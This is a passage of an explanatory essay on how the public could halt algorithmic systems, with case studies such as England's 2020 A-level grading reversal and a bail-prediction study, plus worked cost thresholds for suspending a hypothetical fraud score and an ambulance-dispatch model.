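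Even a perfectly representative vote can be unjust. Suppose the invented city's fraud score saves €2 million a year, which the city uses to raise housing benefit by €100 a year for each of its 20,000 claimant households. The score also wrongly stops payments to 400 of those households, who fall behind on their rent. If each household votes in its own interest, they keep the score by 19,600 votes to 400. The 400 are no better off than if the benefits office had made the decision.

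US ballot measures show that this is a real danger. Barbara Gamble found in *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) that voters had approved more than three-quarters of measures restricting the civil rights of minorities, but only about a third of all ballot initiatives and referendums. Zoltan Hajnal, Elisabeth Gerber and Hugh Louch (2002) found that non-white voters in California were nearly as likely as white voters to be on the winning side of ballot measures overall, but regularly lost on the few measures aimed at minorities, where a minority most needs protection.

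A right that courts enforce protects people however many others support them. One person can bring a case, and the judge decides whether the operator broke a rule, regardless of how popular the system is. The Dutch court that ended SyRI, for instance, overruled a law that an elected parliament had passed. In the invented city, anti-discrimination law might help the 400 households if most of them were headed by women, since many cleaners and carers are women. The city would then have to justify a score that put women at a disadvantage. If the 400 had only irregular wages in common, they might have no claim, because few laws protect people on that basis.

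A majority can also stop a system that a minority depends on. Voters who dislike AI might tell their city to stop using it in public services, including the automatic captions that let deaf residents follow council meetings. In the United States, disability law requires public bodies to communicate effectively with disabled people, so the city could switch off the software but would have to pay someone to type the captions instead.

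The Massachusetts law that voters kept in 2010 works similarly. If less than 10% of a town's homes count as affordable, developers who include enough affordable homes can bypass its zoning rules. Residents can still object to a project, but a hostile local majority has less power to keep poorer people out.

Courts can't replace public votes, because a system can harm people without breaking any law, as RUGs did. Courts also take time, and legislators can change most of the laws that judges apply. But without enforceable rights, smaller groups would have no protection from larger ones if the affected public could halt a system.

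### The exam grades England withdrew in four days

Halting a system also means using something else in its place, which may be worse. The government faced this problem in England in August 2020, when protests forced it to abandon an algorithm that had just graded a whole year group.

English universities mostly select school leavers by their A-level exams. They usually make offers before the exams, on condition that the student gets certain grades. When the government cancelled the exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected many schools to be generous, so it used an algorithm to bring grades into line with previous years.

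The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results. Suppose teachers gave six A grades in a chemistry class of 20, but only 10% of the school's chemistry students had received an A in recent years. If this year's class had done about as well in earlier exams as previous classes, the algorithm would give an A to the top two students in the ranking and lower the other four students' grades, however good their work was. It kept the teachers' grades in very small classes because there were too few past results to use.

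Students received their results on 13 August. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of students had at least one grade lowered. The results led to widespread protests, Tidman reported in *A-level results* (2020). The protesters had no formal power over Ofqual, but their pressure led it to announce on 17 August that students in England would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's. Scotland had abandoned a similar process the week before.

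The reversal produced a large increase in top grades. Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) shows that 25.2% of grades were A or A* (the highest grade) in 2019 and 27.6% under the algorithm. With teachers' grades the share was 37.7%. The increase varied between types of school.

| Type of school or college | A or A* in 2019 | Under the algorithm | Final grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
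| Academies, the largest group of state schools | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Further education colleges | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Critics had attacked the algorithm for favouring private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The gap between private schools and academies did grow under the algorithm, from 20.2 percentage points in 2019 to 23.3, but the reversal widened it further, to 24.5. Ofqual found no evidence that either set of grades was systematically biased against disadvantaged students once it took other differences into account.

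Universities had already begun filling their places. By the morning of the reversal, more than 190,000 applicants aged 18 across the UK had been accepted by their first-choice course, and another 85,000 had taken other places or were still deciding, according to Times Higher Education's *U-turn on A-level grades leaves university admissions in disarray*. The admissions service, UCAS (2020), estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first choice now met its conditions. Most of these students had applied to more selective universities, and only 7% came from the areas where young people are least likely to go to university.

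The UK government lifted its limits on places in subjects such as medicine and teacher training, and agreed with universities that students would get a later start or an alternative if their course was full. *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn* (McKie, 2020) reported that by 11 September, 13,050 of the 15,000 students who had lost a place because of the algorithm had one at their first or second choice, or on a course with similar or higher entry requirements. The reversal therefore helped most of these students.

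Schools also set the grades in 2021, when Ofqual did not use an algorithm, and most research covers both years. *Reshuffling University Access* (Ninomiya) found that some of the most selective courses almost doubled their intake. Private-school students gained more than state-school students with similar earlier results, while disadvantaged students got little extra help into selective universities. *Beyond teacher assessed grades* (Tuckett, Perrott and colleagues, 2026) found that the higher grades slightly widened the gap between private and state schools in access to university courses but narrowed the gap between men and women. It concluded that external exams are the fairest method. The University of Cambridge's *Pandemic grade inflation strengthened university prospects* was more positive, reporting that both disadvantaged and private-school students benefited.

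The protesters were right that a student should not lose a grade because of how earlier students at the same school had done. But stopping the algorithm after results day left the government little choice but to accept the teachers' grades, including the overgenerous ones. A parliamentary committee had warned in July, before any student had a grade or any university had filled a place, that the process could be unfair. A halt then would have left several weeks to look for a better method. Much of the harm came from stopping so late, which is an argument for giving people the power to halt a system before it goes into use.

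Ofqual could at least switch to grades that teachers had already submitted. Other operators may no longer be able to work without their software. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone fraud detection system, but social workers had by then lost skills and much of their work remained automated.

### What stopping a better algorithm might cost

A halt does the most harm when the algorithm makes better decisions than the people who would replace it. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, suggested that this harm could be very large. The researchers used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date if released before trial. They then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided whom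 to release.

In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. It could also achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in who was jailed. If these results held in practice, people who vetoed such an algorithm could keep thousands of others in jail unnecessarily.

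The result depends on several assumptions. Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have come to court, so the researchers estimated this from released defendants with similar records. Judges might have noticed something in the courtroom that the records did not show, but the algorithm still did better when the researchers checked for this by comparing lenient and strict judges. The simulation also assumed that the algorithm's choices would take effect unchanged, whereas real bail algorithms usually advise a judge.

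This last assumption has proved the most important. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that after Kentucky required judges in 2011 to consider risk scores, the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and even this change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Of the two later studies of judges described above, the one from a large city is consistent with the simulation, but the Dane County trial found that relying on the risk score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made.

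People could therefore lose a great deal or almost nothing by halting a bail algorithm, depending on the tool and on what judges do with it. Californians who voted against Proposition 25 probably gave up much less than the simulation would suggest, because judges would still have made many of the decisions. To know what they would lose by halting a system, people need results from its use in their own courts or agencies.

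### Speed and rivalry

A public veto could also delay AI that people need. If a diagnostic tool would save 100 lives a month and a panel takes six months to approve it, 600 people die whom the tool would have saved, and nobody will be able to name them. If a careful developer of general-purpose models waits for public approval, it may also lose customers and staff to a developer that does not wait, or to a company in a country where the public has no say. The public would then have less influence over the most capable models than before.

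Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if governments and companies invest in better ones. AI could help, for example by drafting statements that people with different views can accept. They argue that people who want democracies to stay ahead of their rivals presumably want to protect democratic values, and that letting the public help govern AI puts those values into practice. They add that better decisions and regulation might speed up innovation, and that a democratic process could calm a race between developers by giving each one evidence of the others' intentions and a predictable procedure.

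The point about values is the weakest of these, because a developer that acts on them can still lose the race. The suggestion that a democratic process could calm a race is more useful, but the process would do so only if rivals took part or at least believed what they saw of it. Neither Ovadya and colleagues nor the critics they answer measured how much a public veto would slow a company, or whether a rival would gain from it.

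The citizens' juries give a rough idea of how long a panel would take. The Swiss assembly met on two weekends in November, the Belgian panel on three between February and April, and the Irish health jury from September to December. Recruiting members takes longer still. A panel that starts after a company finishes a model could therefore delay the release by several months, although the company could save time by convening the panel during training.

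If a developer is nine months ahead of a reckless rival, a single three-month review leaves it six months ahead. If it releases four models a year and each needs a three-month review, it could lose its whole lead. Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against requiring a vote on every update, but a weaker one against allowing a veto over a few very consequential releases.

Most systems that people have tried to halt are not in a race. Arkansas would not have fallen behind another state by keeping its nurses, and Australia had no competitor in recovering welfare debts. Its Robodebt system did much of its damage because it was fast. In a week it sent out as many notices as the number of files staff had previously checked in a year.

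## Designing a power to halt

Anyone drafting a law or contract that lets the public halt an AI system has to decide who can start a halt, what evidence they need, and how long it lasts. They also have to decide who can override it, what the operator uses during the halt, and whether the operator must reopen decisions it has already made. The invented city that gives housing benefit claimants a fraud score can illustrate most of these choices.

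### Who can start a halt

A halt starts fastest if one person on the spot can order it. In Sweden, a safety representative can stop work at once if it poses a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or health. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, an employer who disagrees has to call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next. The authority then either bans the work or lets it resume, and both sides can appeal to a court. A mistaken order usually stops work for only a day or two, so relying on one person's judgement does little harm. Checking whether a fraud score wrongly flags cleaners might take months, and one person's mistake would do far more harm.

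A petition requires more people to agree, but the threshold can exclude those who most need the power. If the city required signatures from 500 households and the score wrongly stopped payments to 400, those 400 could not halt the score even if all of them signed. A threshold set as a share of the households whose payments have stopped would be fairer than a fixed number, as long as the share was realistic, unlike Facebook's 30% turnout threshold.

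An automatic trigger does not depend on anyone organising a campaign. For example, use of the score might stop whenever a tribunal finds the same error in five cases within three months. The office could settle cases early to avoid a fifth ruling, as the Australian government tried to do over Robodebt, so the trigger should count settlements too.

Courts can also order a halt if the law lets people ask for one. San Diego's original surveillance ordinance allowed anyone to seek a court order against a serious violation. The city removed that right in 2024 and kept only the right to sue for damages, which people can't use if they never find out that the city watched them.

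### What different kinds of evidence are worth

A petition and a series of tribunal rulings are not equally good evidence that a system is faulty. Suppose 1,000 cities each use a similar fraud score, and 100 of the scores have a serious fault. People petition against half of the faulty scores and a quarter of the sound ones, since some sign only because they dislike being scored. That makes 50 petitions against faulty scores and 225 against sound ones, so a score that attracts a petition has about an 18% chance of being faulty.

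Now suppose tribunals find the same error five times in 60 of the faulty scores and 45 of the sound ones. A score with five such rulings then has a 57% chance of being faulty. Whether 18% or 57% justifies a suspension depends on how much harm would come from suspending a sound score and from keeping a faulty one in use.

### When a temporary suspension is worthwhile

Suppose a reviewer needs *T* months to find out whether the score is faulty, and the city must decide whether to suspend it until then. Let *p* be the chance that it is faulty. Compared with whatever would replace it, a faulty score does harm worth *h* a month, and a sound one brings a benefit worth *b* a month. Switching to the replacement and back costs *s*.

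If the city leaves the score on, the expected cost is the harm it does if it is faulty, *p* × *h* × *T*. If the city suspends the score, it loses the benefit of a sound one, (1 − *p*) × *b* × *T*, and pays *s* in any case. Suspending is worthwhile when

*phT* > (1 − *p*)*bT* + *s*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*h* + *b*)*T* > *bT* + *s*, and therefore

*p* > (*bT* + *s*) / ((*h* + *b*)*T*)

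Suppose a faulty score costs claimants €400,000 a month in missed rent and debt, and a sound one saves the city €100,000 a month. The review takes three months, and the switch costs €60,000. With money in thousands of euros and time in months, *h* = 400, *b* = 100, *T* = 3 and *s* = 60, so the threshold is 360 / 1,500, or 0.24. The city should suspend the score if there is more than a 24% chance that it is faulty. The threshold is below 50% because a faulty score does four times as much harm each month as a sound one does good.

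The five rulings would justify a suspension, but the petition alone would not. The petition could still justify a quick check of a random sample of decisions, which would give the city a better estimate of *p*.

| Change to the example | Suspend if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The review takes six months | 22% |
| The review takes one month | 32% |
| The review takes three days | Never |
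| Switching costs nothing | 20% |
| The city can later recover 80% of the savings it loses | 10% |
| The city counts harm to claimants double | 13% |

During a three-day review, switching away from the score would cost more than the harm the score would do, even if it were certainly faulty, so the city should leave it on and finish the review. A longer review lowers the threshold for suspending the score because it spreads the switching cost over more months. The city still should not prolong the review, because a mistaken suspension would cost €660,000 over six months but only €160,000 over one.

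US judges face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a trial settles who is right. Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, condensed their usual test into a formula. A judge should grant the order if the harm of wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that refusal is wrong, exceeds the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting it is wrong. The city's rule makes the same comparison but treats the length of the review and the cost of switching separately.

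Posner meant the formula to help judges think, not to be a new legal standard, and accepted that judges usually cannot put numbers on its parts. A city would have the same difficulty, but it may not need exact numbers. If the benefits office puts the chance of a fault at 30% and claimants put it at 60%, they do not need to settle the disagreement, because both figures are above 24%.

### What the rule leaves out

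The rule adds up costs without regard to who bears them. A loss of €400,000 could mean €1,000 from each of 400 households that cannot pay their rent, or €20 from each of 20,000 households that would barely notice. The city could give more weight to the first kind of loss. Counting it double would lower the threshold to 13%. How much weight to give it is a political choice, and the affected public has a good claim to take part in that choice.

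The threshold also depends on whether losses can be undone. If the city suspends a sound score, it may pay some fraudulent claims but can recover much of the money later. A family that loses its home because of a faulty score may not get it back, even if the office eventually pays everything it owed. The city should therefore count only the lost savings it could not recover. If it could recover 80% of them, *b* would fall from 100 to 20 and the threshold to about 10%.

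In *Irreparable Benefits*, the law professor Douglas Lichtman (2007) points out that a wrong decision can also give someone a lasting gain they should not have had. A vendor that charges for each household it scores would keep earning fees while a faulty system kept running. A rival vendor might win the city's business if claimants halted a sound system. Lichtman thinks judges should count such gains as well as harms, partly because the gains affect how people behave. Here, they give the first vendor a reason to prolong the review and the rival a reason to fund the petition for a halt.

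One way to discourage strategic halts is to make whoever requests one cover the losses if they are wrong. In Posner's case, a large medical supplier had to post a $5 million bond for this purpose. But a claimant who cannot pay the rent would be unable to post a bond, so the same requirement would mostly stop honest complaints.

US federal contracting has a halt that companies can trigger without a bond. If a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in time, the winner cannot start work while the GAO considers the protest, for up to 100 days. Congress asked the GAO to propose a way to make companies that lose protests over defence contracts pay the costs. GAO's *Bid Protests* takes no position on whether to charge them. It relies instead on dismissing weak protests early, and proposes clarifying that allegations must be credible and supported by evidence. Bloomberg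 Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop* (2026) warns that charging unsuccessful challengers could deter smaller companies.

Companies that can delay a defence contract by protesting it do not seem to abuse this power much. A RAND study found protests against fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts and concluded from their steady success rate that companies generally had good grounds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But companies have to pay lawyers and may want to stay on good terms with a customer. People who can sign a petition for free might be less selective. Even rare protests may also cause expensive delays, and the GAO reports that the Defense Department does not track what protests cost it.

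An evidence requirement suits the fraud score better than a bond does, but only if claimants can get the evidence. The office would have to publish the score's error rates, or let an independent auditor measure them, before it could fairly demand proof of a fault.

### Who can override a halt

The agency that awarded a federal contract can override the automatic halt. It must state in writing that going ahead is in the country's best interests, or that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow it to wait. The challenger can then ask a court to review those reasons.

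A dispute over a warehouse for emergency medical supplies tested this arrangement. A company protested on 20 November 2023 after losing the contract to run the warehouse, and the agency overrode the resulting halt 17 days later. The company sued within a week, and a court ruled eight days later that the override was arbitrary. In February 2024 the GAO upheld the protest itself, and the agency withdrew its override.

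The government appealed, arguing that the company should also have had to meet the usual test for an injunction, such as by showing irreparable harm. Writing for the appeals court in *Life Science Logistics, LLC v. United States*, Judge Stark (2026) rejected this argument because Congress had already decided that a protest should halt the contract. The company only had to show that the agency's reasons for restarting it were bad.

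The same principle would help claimants. If the office overrode a halt and claimants then had to prove that the score was faulty, they would be in the same position as before the halt. They should only have to show that the office's reasons for overriding it do not hold up. They would also need a quick ruling. The appeal over the warehouse took more than two years, which would have been too late to help a company that had lost in the first court.

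The city could instead give the override to someone outside the office. In Sweden, an employer who disagrees with a safety representative cannot restart work on their own authority. The city council could hold the override, but if it depended on the money the score saved, it would need a high voting threshold, such as a two-thirds majority, to use it.

### Expiry and the burden of proof

A system can have permission to run until someone stops it, or permission that expires unless someone renews it. This choice can decide the outcome even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that on the nine-member board overseeing the fraud score, four members want to keep it, three want to end it, and two abstain because they have not seen enough evidence. If any decision takes five votes, the score stays when the board must vote to end it and expires when the board must vote to renew it.

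The default determines who has to persuade the board's undecided members. If the score stays in use unless the board stops it, opponents need to win over both undecided members, and the office can keep them undecided by withholding the score's error rates. If permission to use the score expires unless the board renews it, the office needs one more vote, so it has a strong reason to publish the error rates. Expiry therefore suits systems whose operators hold most of the evidence.

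Letting approvals expire unless they are renewed also has drawbacks. A board that must renew dozens of systems may approve them all in one vote, and a sound system could lapse because a meeting ran out of time. San Diego originally required its council to uphold or set aside each approval every year, which forced a decision without ending a system automatically. The city dropped that requirement in 2024.

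The halt needs a default outcome in case the review does not finish on time. If the score came back automatically after three months, the office could defeat the halt by handing over its data slowly. If the score stayed off until the reviewer cleared it, a slow or hostile reviewer could end a sound system by doing nothing. The default should go against whoever causes the delay, so the halt should continue while the office withholds data and end if the reviewer misses the deadline without a good reason. The court in Nanterre applied the first part of this rule when it suspended a company's AI tools until the company had finished consulting its staff.

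### The replacement and past decisions

Before a system goes live, the operator should have to name a replacement to use during a halt, and it should have to test that replacement regularly. The options include an earlier version of the software, a simpler rule, trained staff, and a temporary decision in the person's favour. For benefits, a temporary decision in the person's favour is often the safest, because the office can keep paying people while investigators check their claims. An operator that lets its staff lose the skills to work without the software makes any halt more disruptive, and can then cite that disruption as a reason not to allow one.

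A halt protects people from future decisions but does not help those the system has already harmed. To help them, the operator could reopen only the decisions people complained about, reopen any decision on request, or recheck every decision. Because few people challenge decisions, rechecking them all would correct far more mistakes. This would usually take little work, since the operator already has the records.

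Rechecking may also reveal people who gained from the fault. The office could reasonably let them keep money they received in good faith, as England's exam regulator let students keep the higher of two grades. Otherwise, some claimants would have a reason to oppose any investigation.

### Whether a process is good enough to bind

Ovadya and colleagues define Democracy Levels that run from no public power (L0) to public control of the decision-making process (L5), and offer two tools for choosing between them. One, the Levels Decision Tool, is a list of questions about the decision and the organisation that now makes it. Some answers favour sharing more power, for instance if the decision significantly affects outsiders, involves great uncertainty or depends on local knowledge. Others favour sharing less, for instance if the law is already clear or the decision is part of an emergency response.

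Some answers can support different conclusions. A shortage of time rules out elaborate processes, but an organisation can agree in advance on how a democratic process will handle recurring urgent situations. The tool also includes a question about whether the process will have enough money, given the importance of its decisions.

Many of the tool's questions concern the operator's own interests, such as whether sharing power would reduce criticism or the risk of a backlash from regulators. Ovadya and colleagues also intend campaigners to use the tool to find arguments that will persuade an operator. This focus on the operator's interests makes the tool practical, but it could undervalue small groups. Claimants whom the press ignores pose little risk to the benefits office, yet they may need binding power more than anyone.

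The Democratic System Card assesses whether a particular process is fit to hold a particular level of power. It covers three areas:

- **The quality of the process.** Do its members represent the people concerned? Do they have the information and time they need? Can they produce a decision that staff can carry out? Could someone manipulate them, and can outsiders check what they did?
- **The operator's readiness.** Has it committed itself to the result, can it legally and technically do so, and has it fitted the process into its work?
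- **Public trust.** Do people know about the process, are they willing and able to take part, does anyone monitor it, and do they accept it as legitimate?

The paper includes a completed card for a hypothetical assembly of 100 British citizens who spend 60 hours discussing how AI might persuade people. The assembly does well on learning and discussion, but organisers set the initial agenda, and officials would have to interpret the recommendations before acting on them. The assembly could give good advice, but it is not ready to write rules that take effect directly.

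Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a process whose members are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate, because the operator would have to carry out even a bad decision. A backlash against such a decision could also make it harder to share power again.

Operators could easily use this warning as an excuse to deny a panel power, because no process is perfect. The benefits office could give a panel too little money and information and then declare it unfit to decide. An independent body should therefore complete the card and compare the panel with how the office decides now. The paper recommends a similar comparison. A panel needs to meet a lower standard to order a three-month suspension than to order a permanent ban, because a mistaken suspension would last only three months.

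### A fraud score and an ambulance-dispatch model

Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to rank emergency calls and choose which vehicle to send. Compared with dispatchers working alone, a sound model saves five lives a month and a faulty one causes four additional deaths. A review takes a month, and switching to manual dispatch and back causes one death on average. Suspending the model during the review is justified only if the probability that it is faulty exceeds (5 + 1) / (4 + 5), or 67%. A warning sign that would easily justify suspending the fraud score could be far too weak to justify suspending this model.

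The threshold falls sharply if the service can return to the previous version. Suppose the old version saves four lives a month compared with manual dispatch and does not contain the suspected fault. A sound new model is then one life a month better than the old version, and a faulty one is eight lives a month worse. If switching versions causes 0.2 deaths on average, the threshold is 1.2 / 9, or about 13%. The service should therefore require less evidence of a fault to return to the old version than to abandon the software altogether.

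| Choice | Fraud score | Ambulance-dispatch model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a halt | A claimants' panel, or an automatic trigger after five rulings on the same error | The senior doctor or dispatcher on duty |
| Evidence | More than a 24% chance of a serious fault | More than a 13% chance for a return to the old version, or 67% for manual dispatch |
| Length | Up to three months | Up to one month |
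| Replacement | Payments continue while investigators check claims | The previous version, with trained dispatchers as a reserve |
| Who can override | The council by a two-thirds vote, with reasons that a tribunal can review within days | A medical regulator who is available at any hour |
| Default | Permission expires each year unless the board renews it | Permission continues unless the regulator withdraws it |
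| Past decisions | The office rechecks all of them and pays what it owes | The service investigates deaths and serious delays, and compensates people where it was at fault |

Claimants know when their payments stop, and a panel of them can meet within days while the office keeps paying. Someone waiting for an ambulance can't compare their wait with what another model would have given them, and a panel could not meet in time to help. Expiry is also riskier for the ambulance service, because a missed vote could remove a working system overnight.

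The public can still take part in decisions about ambulances. San Diego's surveillance ordinance exempts computer-aided dispatch and related emergency systems, so they do not go through its public approval process even when nothing is urgent. The hypothetical ambulance service could instead give a panel of residents several months to decide whether the model should aim for the shortest average wait or limit the longest waits in rural areas. The panel could also write the rule for when staff must return to the previous version, for example if patients in any district start waiting two minutes longer than before. Both decisions could bind the service, and the doctor or dispatcher on duty would apply the rule.
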